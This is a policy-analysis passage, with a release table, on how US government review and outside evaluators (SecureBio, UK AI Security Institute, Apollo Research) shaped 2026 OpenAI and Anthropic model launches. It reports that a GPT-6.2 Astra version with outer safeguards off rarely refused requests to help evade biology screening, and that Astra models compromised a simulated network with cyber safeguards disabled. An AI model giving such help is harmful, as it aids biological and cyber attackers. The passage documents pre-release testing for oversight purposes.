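| GPT-6 Astra | Released 3 September | US officials saw it and asked for no changes, according to OpenAI; UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested it |
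| GPT-6.1 | OpenAI pulled the release in late September | None known to have caused the withdrawal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Released 9 November | No public decision by the US government |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released 17 November | SecureBio tested it before release; the UK AI Security Institute published cyber tests afterwards |

OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, a level that GPT-5.6 did not reach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside tests of the model's alignment by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. According to OpenAI, the government asked for no changes to Astra, although it had limited GPT-5.6 to 20 companies in June.

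The absence of public restrictions after August is weak evidence that the government's influence had declined, because a veto can shape a proposal even if no one uses it. OpenAI had changed its proposal, reserving Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for selected partners from the start, so the government may have had nothing left to object to. The government could also have become more relaxed, or its new process could have given it enough confidence.

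GPT-6.1 is a different kind of case. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported on 29 September, the day developers signed the White House accord, that OpenAI had withdrawn the release. The timing alone is not evidence that officials asked for the withdrawal, since a developer can hold back its own model without a veto-holder's involvement.

In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the general public but opened Mythos 5.2 only to cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations that applied for it. It had made the same division in June between a guarded public model and a less restricted one. Under its June commitments, Anthropic had to give the government early access to any model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security. There seems to be no public statement of whether Anthropic judged that these models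 met that condition, or of what officials found if they tested them. Because a review could have been confidential, the public record does not show whether one took place.

The review of GPT-6.2 Astra is better documented because SecureBio, an independent evaluator, published its timetable. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio got access on 26 October, reported its first findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. The model was released on 17 November.

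SecureBio tested a version with some of OpenAI's outer safeguards switched off and found that the model itself rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw would have mattered mainly if the outer safeguards had failed. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. SecureBio had no veto, but its early testing allowed OpenAI to fix the problem before launch.

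SecureBio had about three weeks in total, less than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, and delivered its final report only a week after receiving the updated versions. A veto-holder relying on this report would want to know how much of the earlier testing still applied to the version it was approving.

The British government published the results of its cyber tests on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness, so the model had to find its own way in. Both Astra models succeeded with their cyber safeguards switched off. Such tests measure what an attacker could gain by defeating the safeguards, and a veto-holder needs the results before it votes. Outsiders saw the findings only after the launch, though OpenAI may have seen them sooner.
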